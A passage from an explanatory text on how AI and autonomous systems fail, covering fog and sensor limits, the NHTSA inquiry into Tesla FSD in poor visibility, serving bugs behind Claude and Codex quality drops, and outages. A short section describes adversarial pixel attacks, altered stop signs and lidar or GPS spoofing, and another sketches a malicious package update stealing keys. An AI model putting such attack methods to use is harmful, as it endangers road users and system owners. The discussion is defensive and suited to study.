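### Conditions outside the device

Fog scatters light, so an object loses contrast exponentially with distance. A visibility of 100 metres means roughly that 5% of an object's contrast remains at that distance. The fraction remaining at *d* metres is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/100, so a van keeps about 47% of its contrast at 25 metres and about 22% at 50 metres.

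Fog also weakens lidar, because a laser pulse has to cross it twice. For the same van at 50 metres, about 5% as much light would return as in clear air. Radar uses wavelengths of a few millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog barely affects it. But radar gives a much coarser picture, and older automotive radars can have difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a metal sign above the road.

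Other outside conditions need different remedies. Glare may affect only part of an image, and a camera pointing another way may still work. Occlusion occurs when one object hides another, such as a parked bus hiding a child. Even perfect sensors on the car can't remove it, so the software can only allow for what might be hidden. Interference occurs when a sensor picks up signals from other devices, such as another car's radar on the same frequencies.

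Dirt on a car's camera lens can make an image look pale and blurred, and so can fog. The dirt stays in the same part of the image as the car moves, while the effect of fog depends on how far away things are. Software can use that difference to decide whether to wash the lens or slow down.

A slightly worse sensor signal may cause a model to make a much larger mistake. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives several reasons. The training data may omit some conditions or contain wrong labels. Training also tends to favour common cases over rare ones, and a model may rely on an accidental clue. For example, one system for distinguishing bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

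### Corrupted images and deliberate deception

Researchers can measure these effects by taking images with known contents, corrupting them and running the same model on both versions. They might add fog at several strengths, blur the image or delete it. Suppose a model finds 90% of vehicles in clear images, 87% in light fog, 78% in moderate fog and 30% in dense fog. Its average over the three foggy sets is 65%, which hides the sharp drop in dense fog. An engineer deciding when a self-driving car should slow down needs the result for each fog level.

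CURE-TSR, a 2017 collection of traffic-sign images, includes stop signs in both ordinary and harsh conditions. The 2025 National Academies report uses it to illustrate distribution shift, in that a system trained on signs in ordinary conditions would have difficulty recognising those in harsh conditions. A developer can add foggy images to the training data, but this helps less with a kind of smoke or dust that the data doesn't include.

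An attacker can look for the change that causes the most trouble, so attacks are a harder test than random noise. According to the same National Academies report, researchers had not achieved robust accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, a benchmark for image models under such attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when the attacker may alter them within set limits. But these attacks change the pixels directly, which someone standing beside a road usually can't do.

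Physical attacks change what reaches the sensor. In an experiment cited in the 2023 National Academies study, researchers altered a stop sign so that a model classified it as a speed-limit sign. In such a case, the camera works correctly but records a misleading object.

In sensor spoofing, an attacker sends a false signal for the sensor to measure. A false laser echo can make a vehicle detect an obstacle that isn't there, and a false GPS signal can make it calculate that it is on the wrong street. Distance and angle limit both spoofing and attacks that use stickers. A sticker has to remain effective as a car approaches it under changing light, and anyone spoofing a lidar has to keep a signal aimed at a small moving target. A car that combines many images over time is also harder to fool. Success rates measured in a laboratory with a stationary sensor are therefore a poor guide to the danger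 on a public road.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

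On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using the feature killed a pedestrian. CBS News identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y and the place as Rimrock, Arizona. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on 17 October 2024. It had by then identified four crashes, including the one in Rimrock, in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. When it finished this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine.

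NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Investigators learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

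A late warning may be of little use. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres before braking and another 29 metres before it stops. If the alert sounds when a stationary vehicle is 40 metres ahead, the driver will hit it. In the terms defined earlier, losing track of the vehicle is an error inside the system, and the resulting failure is unsignalled if the driver receives no useful warning.

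NHTSA followed up on 2 July with 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked Tesla to break the delay into parts, including the time between an obscuring condition coming into view and the system recognising it, and the time between detection and the driver alert. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. According to the letter, the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

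Tesla wrote in one post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In the letter, NHTSA also asked whether such statements match the system's design and its performance in tests. A driver who believes the post has less reason to take over in heavy snow.

Tesla gave the regulator, NHTSA, a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras, and asked for related messages and test records. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, so despite its title, the document is not yet evidence that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

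The investigation is now an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and includes six more recent incidents that may be related. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says this stage is often the last before a recall. Tesla asked for more time to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved that deadline from 12 August to 23 September. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists no recall from the visibility investigation.

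NHTSA has raised serious concerns but has not announced a final finding of a defect. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

### How engineers try to catch sensor errors

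Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. One standard method weights each reading by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, so precise sensors count for more. This works well when the error estimates are accurate and the sensors fail independently.

Suppose the van is 50 metres away and the camera's estimate is 50 metres, with a typical error of 5 metres. The lidar's typical error is only 0.1 metres, but a timestamp fault makes it report 52 metres. The camera gets a weight of 1/25, or 0.04, and the lidar a weight of 1/0.01, or 100. The combined estimate is

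(0.04 × 50 + 100 × 52) / 100.04 ≈ 52.0 metres.

The correct reading has almost no influence, and the software reports the wrong answer with high confidence. Learned fusion, like the encoder in Waymo's cars, doesn't have to use this formula but can also learn to rely too heavily on a sensor that was accurate in training.

A plausibility check tests for readings that can't be right or don't fit together. It might reject a reading in which a van jumps 30 metres between two images, or detect that a camera's picture has frozen. In the timestamp example, though, comparing the two sensors wouldn't reveal the problem, because a difference of 2 metres is well within the camera's usual error. Comparing the lidar's readings with those of another precise sensor, or with the position of a fixed object on an accurate map, would be more likely to reveal it.

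Checks also raise false alarms. If a check runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 runs, the car will get one about every 2.8 hours of driving. Engineers can make the check less sensitive, but then it misses more real faults. NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off, requesting details of any changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility and how those changes affected the detection of real hazards.

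Automatic braking systems on the road sometimes brake when there is no actual obstacle. In Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, truck drivers describe systems that reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a bend. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of such false braking. In some cases, the truck stopped completely in a travel lane.

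A detector that checks whether the car is still within its operational design domain will make mistakes of its own if it is built on an imperfect model, as the 2025 National Academies report points out. If it also uses the same cameras as the driving software, both can fail at once. Fog that hides a van from the software may also hide the signs of fog from the detector, which then gives no warning. This is a common-cause failure, and a second check on the same images gives much less protection than it appears to.

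When the software does detect that its output is uncertain, the car can slow down. If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies recommend that the car slow down and move closer, which may allow the system to identify it. At a lower speed, the car can also stop within its sensors' range. But if it slows sharply in fog, a driver behind who can't see it may hit it.

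Stopping altogether is safe only in a suitable place. The Waymo cars that waited for human help during San Francisco's power cut added to the congestion. A car that blocks the entrance to a fire station is dangerous even if its passengers are unharmed. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the US Department of Transportation is calling on developers to fix driverless cars that get in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances.

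Tesla's feature leaves the final decision to a person, so it also depends on the cabin camera that monitors the driver's attention. According to Tesla's owner's manual, cited by Digital Trends, this monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. According to release notes reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the monitoring is available more often with hats and sunglasses. It is also less strict in higher-speed driving profiles, which seems a strange choice for a system that relies on the driver to step in.

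### Are cameras enough?

In a post quoted by Jalopnik, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the company's vision system had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more confusion than useful information. He also argued that because people drive with eyes and a brain, cameras and artificial neural networks should be the way to reach a general solution to self-driving.

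When a radar reports an obstacle and a camera shows a clear road, the software has to decide which to follow, and either choice can cause a crash. Each extra sensor also needs its own calibration and timestamps. When the software combines their data, a faulty sensor can override a good one. If Tesla's radar often mistook bridges or signs for obstacles, removing it could have made the cars safer in clear weather.

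The argument that cars can rely on cameras because people drive with their eyes is weaker. People also crash in fog, and careful drivers slow down because they know they can't see. Being able to drive with vision alone on a clear day doesn't mean a car should go without radar in dust. The crashes in the NHTSA investigation happened in the conditions where radar has the clearest physical advantage, and the software meant to compensate for the cameras' limits often did not.

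Tesla says better processing can solve the problem. During an earnings call in April 2025, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the degradation from glare. NHTSA recorded this claim in the document that closed the first stage of its investigation, but it did not yet know when the related update had reached cars or which cars had it. Using the camera's raw counts could plausibly help with glare if ordinary processing discards useful detail, but it would help less in dense fog because it can't recover light that never reached the camera.

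Critics of the camera-only approach can also overstate how well other sensors work. Jalopnik claims that the conditions in these crashes have little effect on radar or lidar, which is reasonable for radar but understates the effect of fog on lidar. The article also suggests that automatic emergency braking, then due to be required in new light vehicles in 2029, might have prevented some of the crashes. According to Land Line, NHTSA has since given major manufacturers until 1 September 2031 to comply, saying that the technology has not progressed as much as expected.

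Waymo's experience shows that extra sensors don't solve every problem either. Other Waymo cars besides the one in Austin have passed stopped school buses. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports that NHTSA began a review of 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to examine whether Waymo's recall had fixed this. Most of the incidents from the regulator's earlier investigation happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. There is no evidence that poor sensor data caused them. They may resemble the flooded-road case, in which the car detected the hazard but drove on.

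Comparing the two companies' crash totals wouldn't settle the dispute, because Waymo's cars drive without a human driver in selected areas, while Tesla's have a supervising driver and can be used almost anywhere. A fairer test would compare similar Teslas, with and without radar, in the same fog. NHTSA requested similar evidence from Tesla, asking for any validation work it did in poor visibility before or after it dropped radar in 2021, and any comparisons between versions. Tesla needed more time to answer that request and seven others. The public evidence strongly supports adding radar for fog and dust, but it does not show that a camera-only car is more dangerous overall.

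## How does the code around a model cause failures?

The code around a model carries data to it, runs its arithmetic and acts on the result. A mistake in this code can make a car hit a pedestrian even when the car's sensors have located her accurately. Programmers wrote the code and can read it line by line, unlike the model's weights. But users see only what the whole system does, so a bug in the code often looks like a fault in the model.

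Tracking software in a driverless car, for example, links successive sightings of an object to work out how fast it is moving. Suppose a woman is wheeling a bicycle across the road. The sensors locate her ten times a second, and the tracker needs five sightings to estimate her speed. The model that labels objects switches between "bicycle", "pedestrian" and "unknown" every 0.4 seconds. If the tracker starts a new record whenever the label changes, no record ever holds more than four sightings, so the car never calculates her speed and treats her as standing still in the next lane. If she is walking at 1.5 metres per second, three seconds later she will be 4.5 metres further across, in the car's path.

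The sensors reported every position correctly. A tracker that kept the old positions would have predicted her path even as the model's labels changed, though an investigator might blame the model for those changes.

### From a request to a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The table shows the steps code takes to process a message to the shop's support agent, with a made-up example of a bug at each step.

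| Step | What the code does | Possible bug | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the input | Joins the system prompt and the conversation, and cuts them to fit | Cuts the newest messages instead of the oldest | The agent ignores what she just said |
| Routing | Sends the request to one of many servers | Chooses a server meant for other work | Worse answers than her friend gets |
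| Computation | Does the model's arithmetic on specialised chips | Rounds some numbers too coarsely | An occasional strange word |
| Choosing tokens | Picks each token using the model's probabilities | Drops the likeliest token | The wrong delivery day |
| Parsing | Extracts values from the model's output | Reads "1,250" as 1.25 | A tiny refund |
| Calling tools | Runs the function the model requested | Runs it twice | Two refunds |

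*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) describes similar bugs in published software. One agent framework ran tools more often than necessary because its code for receiving streamed replies didn't match the model provider's. Another produced broken links to research papers because it didn't check the identifiers it received. Anyone who clicked one of these links would probably suspect the model of inventing the paper.

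The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the code normally discards the unlikely ones and picks one of the rest at random. In top-p sampling, the code keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.99.

Suppose the agent has written "Your parcel will arrive on", and the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.90, "Wednesday" 0.07 and "Monday" 0.025. Those three add up to 0.995, so the code keeps them and discards the rest. If a bug then deletes "Tuesday", the chance of "Wednesday" rises to

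0.07 / (0.07 + 0.025) ≈ 74%.

The customer gets a fluent sentence with the wrong day in it, even though the model's probabilities strongly favoured the right one.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain about poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three overlapping bugs in the software that runs the models. The company denies reducing quality because of demand or server load. It had an interest in denying that it had weakened Claude to save money, but it gives a detailed account and admits several mistakes.

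On 5 August, routing code began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming version with a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of one million tokens. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. It was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

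About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends so many. If 0.8% of requests go astray at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30% chance of being affected at least once:

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30.

The real errors were less evenly spread because routing was "sticky". After one request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others had none. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached its own platform and Google's by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September.

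A separate mistake, on 25 August, affected servers that use Google's TPU chips. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code. Two Opus models had this problem until 28 August and Sonnet 4 had it until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

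The third bug grew out of an earlier rounding problem. Anthropic's code calculated token probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to a more precise 32-bit format to make them faster. Different parts of the calculation could then give conflicting results. For example, probabilities of 0.4005 and 0.4010 both become about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so one part of the calculation treats them as equal while another ranks one higher. In Claude, these conflicts sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic discovered this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

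In late August 2025, Anthropic released new token-selection code that it believed had solved the underlying problem, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a different compiler bug, which affected "approximate top-k", a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut should make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes it returned completely wrong results.

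The bug was hard to catch because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which is good evidence that the fault was in the chip-specific software rather than in the model.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after users reported matching problems, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there. It then switched to an exact method, which no longer slowed the system as much as it once had. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected by either token bug, so the 16% figure covers only the routing error.

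### Why Anthropic's tests missed the bugs

Before a full release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the system, and deployed changes to a small "canary" group. The benchmarks did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A programming agent that writes one bad line may fix it a minute later and still pass the test, but a user would wait longer and pay for more tokens.

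Random variation in test scores also hides small effects. Suppose a model answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, and a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers at random. The expected score falls by only 0.64 percentage points. With 500 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. Testers would need about 31,000 questions in each of two independent runs for the drop to be twice the typical chance difference between them. Even then, they would miss the bug if all the test requests went to correctly configured servers.

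User complaints didn't fill the gap because they described different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules protected users but also made the bugs harder to reproduce, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use, which is the most useful of its planned changes because it could catch a routing error that appears after release.

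OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that its engineers found no single large cause, but did find a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output keeps to a required format. The bug produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model normally handles, and some answers changed language in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Errors in the code thus caused foreign words to appear in English answers from both Claude and Codex, though the errors were different.

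Compaction also caused problems for Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, the scaffolding prompts the model to summarise it, clears the window and continues from the summary. Performance fell as a session went through more compactions. Some loss seems unavoidable because a summary leaves things out, but the code made it worse by summarising earlier summaries. Tibo reports that the team changed this and added a warning advising users to keep conversations short.

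### When a setting changes the system's behaviour

A system's settings belong with its code because changing a setting can alter the system's behaviour even if the program and the weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which strongly suggests that the weights did not cause the problem.

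One of the changes was deliberate. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could choose the old setting, but most kept the new default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. The software worked as its designers intended, so under the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues any fault was in the specification.

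The second was a bug in the scaffolding. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it in later steps. On 26 March engineers added code to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The code instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner, because the system could no longer reuse stored work from previous requests.

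This bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change. The reviewer found the bug when it used the newer Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but a test on one known bug doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on good code.

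The third change, released on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

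None of the three changes produced an error message, so for weeks users had little evidence of a problem beyond their own experience. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD, a chip company, called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users distrusted the explanation when it came.

The May 2025 change to Grok's system prompt had a more obvious effect, because the chatbot kept raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. As Ezell and colleagues explain, a system prompt accompanies every use of an agent through the developer's own interface. An instruction about one subject can therefore affect answers about any other. xAI could remove the instruction without retraining the model, though users might have assumed that xAI had trained these opinions into it.

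Ordinary configuration settings can also produce misleading symptoms. OpenAI described one such incident on its status page. A new configuration made an internal service keep opening connections to a shared system, which used up that system's capacity. Codex then rejected valid requests with error code 429, which normally means that a user has sent too many requests. A developer who trusted the error code would have looked for the problem in their own program.

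### Code from outside the organisation

A package is code that someone publishes for others to reuse. When the shop's developers install one to read scanned receipts, they copy it onto their own server, where it normally has the same permissions as the program that uses it. The package was part of the system's environment until they installed it, but now a bug in it is an internal fault, even though someone outside the shop wrote it. Packages usually depend on other packages, so the shop may also be running code that its developers have never heard of.

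Outside code can cause failures without anyone acting maliciously. Shah and colleagues use the term "dependency drift" for when outside code changes and breaks a program that relies on it. For example, AutoGen, an agent framework from Microsoft, used a setting called `request_timeout` in OpenAI's software for contacting its models. When an update removed support for that setting, agents' requests failed. The compiler behind Anthropic's top-k bug was also outside code, but it already contained the fault, which only took effect when Anthropic changed its own program.

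An attacker could use the same route by stealing the password of a package's author and publishing a new version that reads receipts as well as before but also sends the attacker the shop's secret keys. If the shop installs updates automatically, it would install the malicious code without anyone breaking into its computers. Tests of the support agent would probably still pass, because its answers would be the same. The shop would need to restrict which files and network addresses the package can use, or check what the package does as well as what it returns.

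### What faults do developers report?

To find out which faults occur in agent software, Shah and colleagues studied 40 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. Each project had at least 30 reported issues and more than 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. Keyword searches, other filters and a language model reduced the records to 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes. The researchers took a random sample of 385 of these, keeping the same proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications as in the full set. Two of them read the sample in batches of 25 and developed categories from the faults they found, ending with 34 types in four groups.

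| Group | Faults | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | Interaction with the language model (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 | Interpreting inputs (59) |
| Tools, integration and actions | 62 | Files, databases and other resources (21) |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Software dependencies and environment (72) |
| Total | 370 | |

Infrastructure accounts for about 42% of the classified faults, and tools and integration for about 17%. The most common root cause, with 101 cases, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another expected. Dependency drift was second, with 79. The fault groups add up to 370 faults, 15 fewer than the sample. The counts of symptoms and root causes add up to 352 and 361, and the paper's percentages use those smaller totals. These gaps are too small to change the broad pattern.

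The 42% attributed to infrastructure is a share of the faults that developers reported and resolved. The study doesn't record how often each fault caused a failure, so infrastructure's share of agent failures in use could differ. A package that won't install might affect every new user for a day, while a rare mistake in calculating refunds could go unnoticed for a year, but each would count as one fault. The study also doesn't count successful runs, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

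The selection also favours faults in code. The researchers treated irreproducible issues as noise, but a language model's mistakes are often hard to reproduce because its output varies. The projects also mostly contain the software around models, so their developers can't repair a model's weights there. Random sampling from these records can't correct for the failures they leave out.

Shah and colleagues also asked 145 developers to rate how relevant the fault types were to their work, and the average rating was 3.97 out of 5. One respondent said that many failures were answers that looked correct but were logically wrong, and the researchers agreed that their categories might need to separate such answers more clearly.

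The study is more useful for diagnosis. Of the 24 cases in which an agent behaved strangely, such as by repeating steps or losing track of a conversation, the researchers attributed 12 to the way the software managed its stored state. The caching bug in Claude Code was a fault of this kind. A developer whose agent seems forgetful should therefore check what the scaffolding is sending to the model before blaming the model.

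### How engineers limit bad changes

Shah and colleagues recommend version pinning, which means recording the exact version of every package so that each installation uses the same code until a developer decides to update it. Pinning would stop the malicious update in the receipt example from arriving automatically, but it would also block security fixes, so someone has to keep reviewing new versions and deciding when to adopt them. Pinning also can't correct a fault in the pinned version or stop the supplier of a hosted model from changing that model.

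With a staged release, only a few users get a new version at first. This limits the damage, but rare faults may not appear in a small group. If the shop gives a new version to 1% of its 10,000 daily conversations, and a bug affects one conversation in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once on the first day is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

After a week, the chance is still only about 50%, and someone must also recognise the bad answer as a bug. A staged release of Claude's original routing code couldn't have shown how it would interact with a load-balancing change made more than three weeks later.

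Comparison tests, which run the same inputs through two versions of the code, are most sensitive when the outputs should be identical. OpenAI's Codex team compared the exact tokens that its software had sent to the model over several months and found two extra newline characters. Further tests indicated that these did not affect performance. Comparing the model's answers is harder because they vary from run to run, so testers need many runs and well-chosen tasks. Anthropic's first set of tests missed the effect of its word limits, but a broader set detected it.

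Changes can also interact, and nobody can test every combination. During its investigation, the Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Sixty independent switches have 2⁶⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. Removing unneeded switches is therefore sensible even if none has caused a known fault.

Rolling back to an earlier version works well if engineers know which change to reverse. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI stopped an internal service from retrieving essential user data. ChatGPT, Codex and the API all had problems, including failed logins. Engineers reversed the update after about 51 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). But a bug stopped the deployment system from blocking the faulty configuration, and an automatic process installed it again, causing a second disruption that lasted about 34 minutes.

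Pausing changes can also cause failures. OpenAI reports another incident in which a safety mechanism had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

Rollback also can't undo what a system has already done. If a bug makes the support agent issue duplicate refunds, restoring the previous code will stop new ones, but the shop still has to find the customers it overpaid and ask for the money back.

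## What happens when a network or outside service fails?

A shop can reverse a bad change to its own code, but when an outside service fails, the shop usually has to wait for another company to fix it. The support agent reaches its hosted model and the order service over a network. Either service can stop responding, respond slowly, or return wrong or outdated information. The company running either service can also change how it behaves without telling the shop. Software can easily detect a dead connection but may never detect that a model has changed.

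### No connection

Suppose a customer asks which boots to buy, and the agent can't connect to the order service to see what she bought before. The scaffolding quickly gets an error. If the shop's developers designed it to leave the order history out when this happens, the model can't distinguish a customer whose history failed to load from one who has never bought anything. It may then present generic advice as personal, like the rate-limited agent that Ezell and colleagues describe. Stating in the model's input that the history is unavailable would make this much less likely.

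A lost connection causes more trouble when the agent is changing something. Suppose it asks a payment company to refund £40 and the connection drops before the answer arrives. Either the request never reached the company, or the company made the refund and the confirmation got lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may get £80, and if it doesn't, she may get nothing. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique reference number and have the payment company act on each number only once. The agent can then repeat the request safely, but only if the company supports this.

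Developers also have to decide what a check should do when it can't run. In June 2026, Codex users received false "too many requests" errors. OpenAI explains that a component supporting its rate limits had become unhealthy, and the software treated requests as over the limit. Letting every request through would have kept people working but removed the limit while the system was short of capacity.

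### Slow answers and overload

To the agent, an answer that will take ten seconds looks the same as one that will never come. Developers therefore set a timeout, after which the agent stops waiting. A short timeout abandons some requests that would have succeeded, and a long one keeps customers waiting for nothing. Even rare delays add up. If 1% of lookups take longer than the timeout, and a conversation needs five of them, the chance of at least one timeout is

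1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

Trying again often works when the trouble is brief, so a lot of software does it automatically. But retries can keep an overloaded service down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the order service can handle 100 lookups a second and normally receives 60. Each shop's software waits 3 seconds for an answer and makes up to four attempts. If the service stalls completely, the load rises to

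60 × 4 = 240 lookups a second.

When the service restarts, its load is more than twice what it can handle. If it processes requests in the order they arrived, it soon spends all its time on requests that the shops have already abandoned, while the shops keep sending new ones. The service stays down even though it could easily handle its normal load.

The shops can help by waiting longer after each failure before they retry, and by adding a random delay so that they don't all retry at the same time. They can also use a circuit breaker, code that stops sending requests after several failures in a row and later sends a single request to test whether the service has recovered.

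Load built up in a similar way during an OpenAI outage on 19 July 2026, although OpenAI didn't specify in its account how much of the load came from retries. Maintenance by a cloud provider made one copy of a regional database unavailable. An internal identity service relied on that database, and the remaining capacity couldn't handle all the work, so requests slowed or failed. This made OpenAI's caches, which store recent answers for reuse, less effective and put more load on other services. If the share of requests a cache answers falls from 90% to 80%, the load on the database behind it doubles, from 100 to 200 of every 1,000 requests.

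OpenAI's failover mechanism, which moves traffic to healthy computers elsewhere, did not redirect enough traffic. Protective controls then rejected requests to stop the overload from getting worse. Some people couldn't load or continue their ChatGPT conversations, and voice, file and some Codex requests failed. Engineers started redirecting traffic by hand about 38 minutes after the trouble began, and everything was working again about 19 minutes later. OpenAI plans to test whether its services can survive the loss of a database copy, and to improve its retry and circuit-breaker controls.

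### One network fault, many products

Four days later, a fault in another company's network affected even more of OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI, an infrastructure provider's maintenance system mistakenly extended routine network maintenance to additional devices, including some that carried traffic into and out of whole regions. The maintenance removed routes for this traffic, so requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they depended on failed or timed out. Users saw errors in ChatGPT, Codex, the API, file search and image moderation, which might have looked like several separate bugs.

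The trouble began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. The provider reversed its change and had restored regional connections by about 11:26 a.m. The provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, then activated in more regions and dropped legitimate traffic. OpenAI's engineers had to get the provider to lift that protection, and the last services recovered at about 2:26 p.m., nearly seven hours after the start. OpenAI doesn't say what triggered the protection, though a rush of returning users can resemble an attack.

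A shop that used OpenAI's API that day had a contract with OpenAI but probably none with the network provider. It couldn't inspect the faulty system or press for a repair, and its own logs would have recorded only that requests to OpenAI were failing.

### Wrong or outdated information

A service can respond promptly and in the correct format but still give old information. Suppose the order service copies the courier's records every six hours, so its copy is three hours old on average. If 2% of parcels change status each hour, about 6% of the agent's answers about parcels will be out of date.

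The simplest protection is to store the time of the last update with the data. The agent can then say that the parcel was at the depot at nine this morning, which remains true even if a van has since collected it. A plausibility check can reject a delivery date earlier than the order, but it won't catch a wrong date that is plausible. Comparing the order service with the courier's website won't help much if both use the same courier database.

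Information can also become wrong when it passes from one system to another. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare debts. Its automated system treated an averaged estimate of a person's fortnightly income as the exact amount they had earned. The scheme raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts. Iyer acknowledges that the estimates came from simple arithmetic, not a learned model, but a support agent can make the same mistake. If the courier supplies an estimated delivery date and the scaffolding labels it "delivery date", the model may promise the customer that day.

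### A service that changes without notice

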